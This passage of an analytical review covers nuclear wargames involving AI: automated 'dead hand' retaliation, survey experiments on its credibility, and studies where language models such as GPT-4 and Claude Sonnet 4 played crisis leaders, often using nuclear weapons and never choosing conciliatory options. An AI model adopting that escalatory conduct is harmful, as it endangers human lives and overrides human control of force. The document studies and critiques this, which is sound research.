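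A government could try to convince an enemy that its retaliation is automatic by demonstrating the system, or by stating publicly that it is on, which would stake its leader's reputation on the claim. The enemy's spies might confirm it. Schwartz and Horowitz also expect the claim to be more believable if the country has the technology, the stakes are high and its leader seems willing to take great risks. It would also be more plausible from an autocrat known to distrust his own officers. Letting the enemy inspect the software would be the best proof, but no government is likely to do this because the enemy might find a way to disable it.

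Our State would have struggled to convince anyone that it had built an automatic launcher in the middle of an invasion. A test launch at that point could have looked like the start of a nuclear attack.

The enemy does not have to be certain, however. Let b be the probability, in Other State's view, that the system is on. Let a be the chance that a system that is on would launch after an attack, and h the chance that Our State would manage to retaliate without it. Other State then faces:

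risk of retaliation = b × a + (1 − b) × h

Suppose the exploit leaves Our State a 10 per cent chance of retaliating by ordinary means, while an automatic system would launch 90 per cent of the time. If Other State thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the system is on, it will put the risk of retaliation at 30 per cent (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1), three times its estimate if it were sure that Our State was bluffing. But if the exploit would also disable the system nine times out of ten, the system's chance of launching falls to about 10 per cent, and announcing it adds nothing even if Other State fully believes the announcement. A cabinet that fears hacking therefore has to convince its adversary that hackers can't disable the system, without explaining how the system works.

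Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government might deliberately stay vague about whether its system is on, much as Washington is vague about whether it would defend Taiwan. This would keep some of the deterrent effect and reduce the damage to its reputation if it backed down. Vagueness about what triggers the system is riskier, because the enemy cannot avoid a line it does not know about. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a state attacking an adversary's algorithms might blind the adversary and set off a dead hand. Other State's hackers could stay clear of Our State's NC3 only if they knew which networks belonged to it, and Our State would probably not want to reveal that.

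### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested their theory in three survey experiments in Britain, and registered their predictions before collecting the data. In the scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, which Britain is bound to help defend as a fellow NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

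In one version, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version, the system is on.

Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, which measured the threat's credibility. They said how strongly they would support or oppose British forces crossing the line, which measured their willingness to back down. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line.

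The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, and about half read each version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and dropped the sentences saying who or what would make the final decision, because a real system might well include an override. In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament took the survey with this milder wording. Because so few MPs were available, Schwartz and Horowitz showed each of them both versions, in random order.

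The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the one that Putin controlled.

| Outcome | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No clear difference | About 9 points higher |
| Expected nuclear use by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

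The MPs' percentages come from the 2025 version of the paper by Schwartz and Horowitz. For the second public survey, the published article reports only that the results matched the first survey's, except that the effect on willingness to back down was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. The War on the Rocks article reports a credibility effect of just over 13 points for a public sample of more than 1,000, probably this survey.

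The 12.3-point effect is fairly secure. Its p-value is below 0.001, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval no wider than about 5 to 20 points. The MPs' result is much less secure. A difference of 9 points among 117 people is about ten MPs, and the p-value of about 0.02 implies an interval of very roughly 1 to 17 points. The MPs also answered three questions on which automation might have had an effect. If it had no effect on any of them, and the answers were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be 6 per cent.

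Automation had what Schwartz and Horowitz call "meaningful but modest" effects, and it did not make most people want to give in. In the first public survey, it raised the share who "strongly opposed" crossing Putin's line from 10.9 to 20 per cent, but support for crossing it stayed between 42 and 47 per cent. The MPs' average willingness to back down rose from 2.8 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. If the scale starts at 1, the average MP still leaned towards defending Estonia.

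### Where the three studies disagree

According to the theory, automating a threat makes it more believable, and people back down because they believe it. Both public samples found the automated threat more believable, but only the first was clearly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down but did not find the threat more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have estimated the same risk in both versions but felt less sure of their estimate when nobody could reason with the computer, and so chose the safer course. Or they may have thought voters would forgive them more easily for backing down before an unprecedented machine. The surveys tested neither explanation. Even in the first public survey, where the theory did best, greater credibility accounted for only somewhat more than a quarter of automation's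 effect on willingness to back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the fear of accidents might help the country making the threat, since a frightened target may give in. But a threat works by making defiance more dangerous than compliance. In the first public survey, automation raised the expected chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 points if it did not, so the extra danger from crossing the line hardly changed. Backing down would make sense if it ended the crisis and led Russia to switch the system off. If the system stayed on, NATO would remain at risk either way, and might decide that destroying the launcher was safer than living with it.

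An open nuclear threat may have much of the same effect as an automated one. Before reading either, everyone in the surveys read a vaguer threat, in which Putin told NATO not to use missiles or aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons. After the vague threat, the MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 34.3 per cent if NATO ignored him. This rose to 38.5 per cent when he openly threatened nuclear use and to 39.1 per cent when he automated the threat. Their willingness to back down also rose, with the open threat alone accounting for about two-thirds of the total increase. The vague threat always came first, so some of the change may only reflect being asked the same question again.

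Schwartz and Horowitz also predicted that automation would make the target more hostile in the long run. But in the first public survey, automation did not significantly increase people's sense of threat, support for military spending or opposition to giving up Britain's nuclear weapons. Most people already felt threatened by Russia in both versions, which left little room for an increase.

### From Estonia to Our State

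The experiments resemble the wargame with the roles reversed. In their scenario, Russia has seized territory and is using a nuclear threat to keep it, as Other State did in the Gray Region. The people surveyed were in roughly the position of Our State's cabinet, deciding whether to fight back. Their answers are better evidence of how that cabinet might react if Other State automated its weapons than of how Other State would react if Our State did.

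Our State's teams wanted to deter an attack on themselves. The set of lecture notes *Credible Commitments* likens a deterrent threat to a trip wire, which a country can set up and then leave alone indefinitely. Compellence, using a threat to make someone act, is generally harder. Schwartz and Horowitz admit that Putin's threat could count as either, since he wants both to stop NATO from attacking and to make it abandon a promise to Estonia. They expect automation to help with both kinds of threat, but they do not compare the two in their experiments.

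The doubt that automation has to overcome is also different. In the Estonia scenario, everyone accepts that Russia can launch a missile, and the only question is whether Putin would. Other State had an exploit that would probably disable Our State's weapons, so it had reason to doubt that Our State could retaliate at all. An automatic system might help more in that case, because retaliation for a nuclear attack is already a believable threat if the weapons still work. But it might help less, because Other State had just shown that it was good at disabling command systems.

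The survey also made the threat much easier to believe than it would have been in the wargame. In the survey's scenario, intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was on, and the trigger was an air or missile attack that both sides could see. In the wargame, Other State would have had only Our State's word that the system was on, and the trigger might have been a covert cyber attack. The wargame had no live opponent, so nobody playing Other State had to decide whether to believe such an announcement. A closer test would give people the exploit, tell some of them that the enemy had automated its retaliation, and ask whether they would still use the exploit. Schwartz and Horowitz leave to future research whether automation could deter a major cyber attack, or a strike meant to kill a country's leaders and cut its communications.

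They do not think a gain in credibility justifies building such a system. Their published article says that the findings do "not at all suggest" that states should adopt one, because automation could make nuclear war more likely and because reducing human control over these weapons raises serious ethical questions. In War on the Rocks they advise NATO countries against it, citing malfunction, hacking, escalation and people's tendency to trust computers too much. They expect most leaders to agree, but worry about governments that fear a strike on their leadership, or that are losing a conventional war and have started taking bigger risks.

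## Other crisis games with AI as weapon, adviser or player

In a few crisis games, players have been given a machine that already works and asked how much they would leave to it. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes one such game, about ships' guns, which 214 national security experts played in 48 teams. Schneider, who led the 580-player game, co-wrote the paper.

### Who aims and who fires

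The players acted as deputy cabinet officials advising the US president in an imaginary crisis in 2026. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and militia forces had fired light weapons at a US helicopter. The American crews were overworked, and their existing defences responded too slowly to the growing number of threats.

The fleet commander wants to switch on a new AI system that links all the ships' defences, distinguishes friend from foe and chooses targets. It has passed its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. According to the briefing, letting it fire without human approval would make the ships 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat. The president asks for a recommendation and lists three priorities in order: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis.

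Each team could choose any combination of seven rules for opening fire. Three of them divided the work between people and the machine:

- the AI picks the target and fires;
- the AI picks the target and a human fires;
- a human does both.

The other four rules covered when to shoot, from firing at any Chinese vessel close to the carrier group to holding fire whatever the consequences. The form separated aiming from firing, which avoided the ambiguity of the "dead hand" orders in the 580-player game.

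The designers randomly varied the AI's accuracy. Some teams read that it assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, and others read 95 to 99 per cent. The designers also varied whether the crew had only basic training on the system or had practised under conditions much like the crisis.

Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on what the human teams recommended. The teams may have decided on principle how much to leave to a machine, whatever its error rate. But the game could also have missed a real effect, because with about 24 teams at each level of accuracy, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 30 percentage points on a rule that half the teams chose. Lamparth and colleagues report their results as differences between people and language models, and do not give the share of human teams that would have let the AI fire by itself.

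In the second move, the president has used the system, regardless of what the team advised. After three days, a destroyer connected to it fires on the militia boats and causes many Chinese casualties. Some teams were then told that China was using the incident to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan, while others were told that China had condemned the shooting but called for calm. This difference changed the teams' responses. Neither move offered a nuclear option, so the game did not test nuclear launch authority.

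### Language models in the experts' place

Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI language models play the same game: GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-16k), GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview) and GPT-4o. They told each model to simulate a team of six people, using the real players' background details, and to imitate human behaviour as accurately as possible. They ran 80 games for each version of the instructions. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

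| | Humans | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions chosen about as often as by humans, out of 21 | – | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| AI accuracy changed the response | No | No | No | No |
| Crew training changed the response | No | Yes | No | No |
| China's behaviour changed the response | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chance of an aggressive second move after an aggressive first | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
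| Chance of an aggressive second move after a restrained first | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

GPT-4o, the newest of the three, matched the experts on the fewest actions. The last two rows are easy to misread because Lamparth and colleagues' scoring counts both full human control of the weapons and letting the AI fire as aggressive. It therefore measures how forceful a team was, not how much it delegated. They call the scoring subjective and use it only for relative comparisons.

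The results were mixed, although Payne's later study, discussed below, summarises this one as finding the models significantly more aggressive than people. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and their second moves showed no clear pattern. GPT-3.5 was the most confrontational, choosing to fire at Chinese vessels about 23 percentage points more often than either of the other models.

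GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often when its briefing listed the president's priorities, even though these included avoiding escalation. This is possibly because protecting American lives came first on the list. With the list, GPT-4 chose two of the rules for holding fire less often, by 24 percentage points each.

The simulated teams also imitated human discussion poorly. Their members made short statements and rarely disagreed, which the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Telling the models to have the players argue did not help. Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's choices.

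GPT-4 and GPT-4o let the AI system pick targets more often than the experts did, but kept a human in charge of firing. Predictions of how much experts would delegate would have been too high if they were based on these models.

### Human games about AI in command systems

Keating (2026), a journalist at Vox, took part in what seems to be a later version of the carrier game and described it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. Stanford's Hoover Institution ran the session in Washington in autumn 2025 for congressional-style policy staff and China specialists. In this version, Keating's group played senior Chinese military officials advising President Xi Jinping on an AI system that had been 95 per cent accurate in tests.

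In the game, Keating's group turned the system on but required a human to give the final order to fire. It malfunctioned a few days later and killed Americans anyway. According to Keating, every group kept a human in the loop and stuck to that choice however dangerous the crisis became. He does not give the number of groups, so this is a participant's report rather than a measured rate. The game also concerned ship defences, and nobody had to decide whether a machine could launch nuclear weapons.

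The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has run two exercises that dealt directly with nuclear command. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier one, part of a project sponsored by the US State Department. Policy specialists and AI researchers played national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. The rounds covered, in order, adopting AI, combining data, using the AI's advice, an attack on that advice, and choosing targets. No round dealt with who should have authority to launch.

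The players trusted human advisers more than machines. They worried that an enemy might have corrupted the data, and that leaders had learned how far to doubt a human source but not an algorithm. The AI researchers questioned whether the systems in the game were realistic. The policymakers distrusted the systems because they were hard to understand.

Some players who distrusted the AI still wanted to leave it running during the crisis to measure how well it worked, although they were not comfortable acting on its output. Players had little concern about a program for limiting casualties, but one that estimated the risk of escalation was much more controversial.

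In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology brought together more than 60 officials, technical experts and others to discuss four imagined futures. Its scenario booklet, *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), raises the question of how AI would affect warning, targeting and advice to leaders in each. In one future, only people can order a launch. In another, governments "edge closer to delegating critical thresholds to code". The scenarios fixed these choices in advance, so participants could discuss the consequences but did not have to decide under pressure whether to hand over authority.

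| Exercise | What the AI did | What people had to do | Nuclear launch authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China game | Defended ships | Set rules for aiming and firing | Not included |
| Hoover game, 2025 | Defended ships | Decide whether to turn it on, and who fires | Not included |
| Four-country exercise | Combined data, advised, helped with targeting | Decide how far to adopt and trust it | Not included |
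| Four-futures workshop | Warned, advised, helped with targeting | Discuss risks and safeguards | Set in advance by the scenario |

The caution in these exercises is consistent with the orders for automated or predelegated launch in the 580-player game. The ship commanders could still reach their weapons, and AI mainly offered them speed, whereas Our State's cabinet feared losing contact with its weapons altogether. A person may refuse to let a machine fire a gun a few seconds sooner and still want some form of automatic retaliation if there might otherwise be no retaliation at all.

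A game about AI advice could be closer to what governments are likely to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) quotes the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, on a tension the workshop revealed. People who operate nuclear command systems are reluctant to add powerful new tools because they do not trust the data, yet Reiner expects AI to "seep into" many parts of those systems, including warning and planning.

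In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) argues for experimental wargames that give AI advice to some human players and not to others. He writes that a structured tabletop exercise by the institute was useful but was not such an experiment. He thinks too much of the debate concerns fully autonomous weapons, which he considers implausible, and too little concerns how a confident prediction or a shorter deadline changes what a leader decides. His proposed experiment would measure that influence, but it would also measure delegation only if players could give the system authority to launch.

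### When models play every side

Computers replaced human players long before language models existed. Lamparth and colleagues cite John Emery's work on political-military games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, in which replacing people with computer models made play look more "rational" but also led to more nuclear use.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) brought language models into this kind of research. The players included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. According to Discover Magazine, one model played all the countries in each game. Its options ranged from peaceful actions, such as trade deals and troop reductions, to cyber attacks, invasion and a nuclear strike. The models tended to escalate and could fall into arms races. Because each model faced only copies of itself, the games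 did not test how different models play against each other.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against each other: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models acted as leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces.

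In every turn, each model went through three stages:

1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent.
2. It predicted what the opponent would do next, and how confident it was.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time, each choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The actions were described in words, without numbers to show which was more severe. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one to simulate an accident. Only that model was told that the escalation was accidental.

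*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side used tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76 per cent. These figures correspond to 20 and 16 of the 21 games. Payne found that actual strategic attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but he found that none ever chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender (quoted in Common Dreams, *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*).

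It is tempting to compare 95 per cent with the 9 per cent of human teams that used nuclear weapons in the second scenario of the 580-player game. But each of those teams made only one plan, while Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns with two players choosing in each, or about 31 decisions. If every decision had an independent 9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

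1 − 0.91³¹ ≈ 95 per cent

The close match is a coincidence, because choices within a crisis affect each other and the two scenarios were different. A rate per game also cannot be compared directly with a rate per decision, so the match does not show that the models were as restrained as people. Payne's tournament had no human players and therefore provides no direct measure of how people would have behaved under the same rules.

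The models had more than 600 opportunities to choose a conciliatory option and never did, which is stronger evidence of something unusual. But the game may have encouraged them not to give way, since every match had a winner and 86 per cent ended in a knockout.

Deadlines made a large difference to who won:

| Model | Games won, no deadline | Games won, with a deadline | All games against other models |
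|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | – | 33% |

The percentages come from very few games. GPT-5.2's overall record of six wins and six losses implies that it played four games without a deadline and eight with one. But the reversal was large, and Payne describes one model as seemingly passive in open-ended crises and willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. The same model could therefore look safe or dangerous depending on which crisis a tester chose.

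### What model-played games are evidence of

Panda and Reddie consider it a category error to treat a contest between language models as a wargame. In their view, wargames are for studying how people think under uncertainty and pressure. Human players bring habits from their careers, persuade or intimidate one another, and can explain themselves afterwards. A language model can also produce an explanation, but researchers struggle to establish why it made a choice. Panda and Reddie therefore accept Payne's study as evidence about "machine psychology" but not about how human leaders would fight a nuclear war.

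Panda and Reddie also think the escalation was predictable. Language models learn from published writing, and the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats, resolve and commitment. Much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments' public statements add to the imbalance, because deterrence gives governments a reason to sound more willing to use nuclear weapons than they may be in private. The explanation is plausible, though Panda and Reddie acknowledge that it is hard to know how different training texts influence a model.

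Their objection matters because people are already using AI simulations to support advice about human wars. In *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, Keay and Peters (2026) present simulations that followed a Heritage Foundation tabletop exercise on nuclear conflict between the United States and China, and argue that a stronger American nuclear posture in the region can deter China. Any part of that argument that depends on what simulated leaders did needs separate evidence that real leaders would do the same.

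League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, answered Panda and Reddie with a small experiment. They had AI players act as Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, and ran three versions of the crisis:

- The players set their own aims. They avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations.
- Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.
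- Red received an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. The players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives in a game rather than from the models' own tendencies. However, they ran each version only a few times and concede that the results cannot show which explanation is right. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, as it assigned no goals at first and let players describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They do not know which difference mattered.

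The carrier game offers some independent evidence that objectives matter, since GPT-3.5 fired more often when it was given the president's priorities. But the three OpenAI models also behaved differently under identical instructions, so objectives and the models' own tendencies probably both matter. They may also interact. For example, an instruction to win could make a model draw more heavily on the coercive strategies in its training data.

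Researchers could separate some of these causes by running four versions of the same crisis, with or without an assigned goal and with moves chosen freely or from a menu. They would need to run each version many times with several models. In War on the Rocks, League and Dawson warn that running one model a thousand times gives a precise answer that can still be wrong, because every run shares the same bias. To detect that bias, researchers have to compare the model with something outside it.

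League and Dawson agree with Panda and Reddie that games between models reveal much more about the models than about people, and they share the pair's enthusiasm for using AI to write scenarios, help umpires and organise the notes from human games. But they disagree with them about whether machine decisions belong in wargaming at all. League and Dawson expect people working with AI to make future decisions, so they want to study the machine's advice and whether the people follow it. They would define wargaming as the study of any decision-maker, human or not.

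Which decision a researcher wants to predict matters more than the argument over the word "wargame". Payne's models could order nuclear strikes because he cast them as national leaders, not because a human cabinet had considered the risks and chosen to give them that authority. His results can help show what might happen after such a choice, but not how likely people are to make it.

### Testing a machine before giving it authority

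Games of this kind could expose dangerous behaviour in a language model that a government was considering for a launch system. Researchers could place the model in Our State's position, cut its connection with the cabinet, and vary whether sensors reported a nuclear explosion. They could count how often it launched without an attack, and check whether a deadline or a slightly different instruction changed its decision.

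Such a test would need many runs. If a model made no false launches in 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. In the earlier invented example of automatic retaliation, automation was worthwhile only if the machine's added risk of a false launch stayed below 0.4 per cent. Showing that would take about 750 runs with no false launches. Even then, the result would apply only to crises like the simulated ones, and an enemy would be looking for a situation the testers had left out.

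Many automatic launchers would not use a language model, and Payne's tournament did not test the sensors and communication links that a system like Perimeter relies on. His method would be more relevant to Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, in which software has to choose a response to an unfamiliar attack.

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely ever to delegate nuclear launch to machines, and that AI is more likely to contribute to war through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of events. If so, the most useful tests would pair a model with human decision-makers. A model that recommends a nuclear strike in every simulated crisis is much less dangerous if its users ignore it, and one that is usually right could still cause a war if they stop checking its advice.

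## Whether the game's comparisons support its findings

Schneider's team compared cabinets that had a cyber exploit with cabinets that did not, and concluded that the exploit made cabinets more aggressive. Internal validity is how well a study shows that the feature it varied, here the exploit handout, caused the difference between the groups. It does not cover whether real leaders would behave the same way.

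Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, explain that they put internal validity first when designing the International Crisis Wargame. To do this, they relied mainly on giving teams their handouts at random. Some teams will always be more hawkish than others, but random assignment should spread them across all the groups. With thousands of teams the groups would be almost identical, but with 115 teams in four groups, one group can easily get more than its share of hawkish teams.

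### 115 decisions, not 580

The 580 players worked in teams of about five and wrote only 115 plans for the first scenario. Each team made one joint decision, so how much the results could vary by chance depends on the number of teams rather than the number of players.

Teams with an exploit ordered a nuclear alert 11 percentage points more often in the first scenario than teams without one. Counting players instead of teams would make this evidence look much stronger than it is. If every player had decided alone, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 3 to 19 points, which would suggest that the exploit had an effect. With teams as the unit, the interval runs from −6 to 28 points, which includes zero.

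Survey answers are less clear-cut, because players filled in separate forms but had just spent an hour or more with their teammates. A standard correction divides the number of players by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the team size and r measures how alike teammates' answers are, from 0 to 1. With five players per team, if r is 0.5, 580 answers carry about as much information as 193 independent ones.

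### Why the study is "quasi-experimental"

Schneider and colleagues call their wargame "quasi-experimental" without defining the term. It usually describes a study in which researchers compare groups they did not form at random. The term does not fit this game very well, because the organisers randomly assigned players to teams and handouts to teams.

They controlled other things less tightly. The sessions ran over several years with different kinds of people, and one session was online. Some teams had their own room while others sat at separate tables in a shared one, although Schneider and colleagues noticed no difference in outcomes and no talk between tables. Schechter and colleagues treat "experimental" as a matter of degree and accept some loss of control in exchange for more varied players.

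Eighteen teams never played the second scenario, but this probably did little harm, because whether a team played it depended mostly on where the team played and not on what it had ordered. The survey after the first scenario is a bigger concern. It asked players with an exploit why they had or had not used it, so only they were reminded of it just before the invasion. The second-scenario comparison therefore measures the combined effect of having an exploit and having just answered questions about it.

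### Nuclear alerts and nuclear use

In the first scenario, 22 of the 57 teams with an exploit ordered a nuclear alert (38.6 per cent), as did 16 of the 58 without one (27.6 per cent). These counts are the whole numbers that best fit the published percentages, and they add up to the published total of 38 alerts. The mismatch in the supplement's group totals does not matter here, because both versions give 58 teams without an exploit.

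The usual formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval, where p is the share in each group and n is its number of teams, is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

This gives a gap of 11 points, plus or minus 17. The interval includes zero, so the first scenario's alerts are compatible with no effect, but also with quite a large one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

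The gap was wider in the second scenario, where "almost 90 percent" of the roughly 50 teams with an exploit went on alert. The interval runs from 2 to 33 points if that means 45 teams, but from −2 to 29 if it means 44, so one team's decision could change whether the result is statistically significant.

The result for nuclear use is much stronger. If all nine teams that used nuclear weapons had an exploit, as Schneider and colleagues report, the split is 9 of about 50 against 0 of about 47. If the exploit had no effect, the chance that all nine would happen to come from the first group is:

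50/97 × 49/96 × 48/95 × … × 42/89 ≈ 0.0018

The chance of a split at least this lopsided towards the exploit teams is about 1 in 570. However, the published percentages account for only eight of the nine teams. If the ninth had no exploit, the chance rises to about 1 in 50, which is still low.

These calculations ignore where the teams played. At MIT and in the larger of the two Naval War College runs, 27 teams reached the second scenario. None of them used nuclear weapons, and only a third had an exploit. At the seven sites where a team used nuclear weapons, 59 per cent of teams had an exploit. Part of the link between exploits and nuclear use could therefore come from differences between the audiences.

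A stricter calculation keeps the number of nuclear-using teams at each site fixed and gives the probability that all of them would be exploit teams by chance. At Stanford, for example, seven of the 15 teams had an exploit and three teams used nuclear weapons, so the probability that all three would come from those seven is 7.7 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities across the sites gives about 0.8 per cent. If the unexplained ninth team had no exploit, the corresponding figure is about 7 per cent. The strength of the game's most striking result therefore depends partly on that team, and the study's public replication files should show which handouts it had.

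The same adjustment reduces the gap in first-scenario alerts from 11 points to about 9. Argentina had many alerts and many teams with an exploit, which explains some of the original difference.

None of the 23 vulnerability-only teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario. With so few teams, that result would still occur about one time in twenty if the true rate were 12 per cent. The game is therefore evidence against a strong tendency to strike first out of fear, but it does not rule out a weak one.

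### When the third hypothesis appeared

In 2021 Schechter and colleagues listed four hypotheses about cyber operations against nuclear command systems:

- they create a reason to strike first;
- they create insecurity that leads to nuclear alert or predelegation;
- they make both sides feel vulnerable, which leads to restraint;
- they play little role in decisions about nuclear use.

Misplaced certainty, the idea that best fits the 2023 results, is not on the list. Schneider and colleagues also write that the players' overconfidence in the exploit "was unexpected for us". They probably developed the third hypothesis after seeing at least some of the data. That is a normal way to discover something, but an independent test of the idea would require new games, not the ones that suggested it.

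Schechter and colleagues had also planned to analyse the results with significance tests, followed by regressions that account for location, age and expertise. The text of the 2023 article compares percentages and reports no significance tests. If no team without an exploit used nuclear weapons, an ordinary regression would not have produced a finite estimate of the exploit's effect on nuclear use, and researchers would need a method designed for small samples.

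### The missing comparison for automation

Schneider and colleagues write in their abstract that "vulnerabilities encourage predelegation or automation". To support this, they would need to show that teams with a vulnerability chose these measures more often than teams without one. They quote vulnerable teams that chose them, but don't report how many teams in any group did.

The following invented figures show why the quotations are not enough. There were about 60 teams with a vulnerability and 55 without.

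| | With a vulnerability | Without | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability matters | 12 of 60 | 2 of 55 | 16 points | 5 to 28 |
| Little sign that it matters | 12 of 60 | 9 of 55 | 4 points | −10 to 18 |

The 12 vulnerable teams could have produced the same alarming quotations whether reading about hackers led them to delegate launch authority or cabinets often delegate it in a nuclear crisis anyway. Teams with an exploit might also delegate because they expect the enemy to retaliate for their own attack.

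All five quoted passages came from teams with a vulnerability. Schneider and colleagues chose them to illustrate how teams responded to a vulnerability, so they do not come from a random sample of the teams that wrote such things. If they did, and vulnerability made no difference, all five would come from teams with a vulnerability only about 4 per cent of the time.

That survey answer is some evidence of cause, since the player wrote that the vulnerability had "incentivized" autonomy. However, the question was "What role did having an NC3 vulnerability play in your response plan?", which encourages people to name a role. The facilitators' notes are unlikely to provide the missing evidence, because Schechter and colleagues thought such notes had little analytic value unless facilitators were trained to record behaviour in a standard way.

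For now, the quotations show that a known weakness can lead a team to hand over launch authority, but not how much it increases the chance that a team will do so.

### What the design choices do to the comparison

Every team played under the same artificial conditions, so those conditions alone cannot explain why the groups differed. They could still have made the differences larger or smaller.

Teams made only one move and faced no opponent, which probably made the exploit look more attractive because no team saw it fail or suffered retaliation for using it. A single move is reasonable for studying immediate responses, as the designers intended, but less reasonable for studying automation, whose main danger is a mistake that appears later.

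The extreme cyber threat helps the comparison because the effects of a strong treatment are easier to detect in a small sample. But the exploit handout combined several attractive features, such as secrecy and a high chance of success, and the game cannot separate their effects. Schneider and colleagues want future games to vary the exploit.

The menu of sixteen actions made plans easy to compare. According to Schechter and colleagues, the designers based the options on what players commonly did in other political-military games. This favours familiar actions, which may be why automation apparently wasn't an option. The menu also made the groups less distinct, because about 15 teams without an exploit ordered the cyber attack anyway. This probably makes the exploit's effect look smaller than it was.

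Using invented countries does little harm to the comparison, because a player who pictures Kashmir instead is equally likely to be assigned to any group. Designers cannot remove such associations completely. In *Wargames as Data*, Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) recall that players of another game treated the large country at the top of an unlabelled map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe.

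Using many sites made the results less dependent on one kind of player, but the organisers could have balanced the four groups within each site without losing that benefit. In the Naval War College session where six of fourteen teams had only the vulnerability, they could have given each handout combination to three or four teams.

In lecture slides, Reddie (2024) lists umpires' decisions, sponsors' biases and secrecy about data among the difficulties of research wargames. This game also avoids the first and last of these, because it had a script instead of umpires and its authors published their materials and data.

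### A three-way trade-off

Reddie and colleagues argue that anyone designing a research wargame has to balance three aims:

- analytical utility, or how clearly the game can answer a research question;
- contextual realism, or how closely it resembles the real world;
- engaging play, or how much the players care about what happens.

Wargame designers tend to have to trade off realism, player engagement and clean data. Realistic detail makes it harder to tell what caused a decision, and some of it, such as choosing rations for thousands of troops, would bore most players. A very simple game gives clean data, but players who don't care about the outcome may choose at random. A wider choice of actions can hold their interest, but the researchers then need more games to find a pattern.

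Reddie and colleagues conclude that the International Crisis Wargame maximises analytical utility. They see the detailed briefing as a concession to realism, but they think the fixed story could weaken engagement because nothing a team does in the first scenario changes the second. But Schechter and colleagues had already reported that their surveys suggested players were heavily invested in the outcome.

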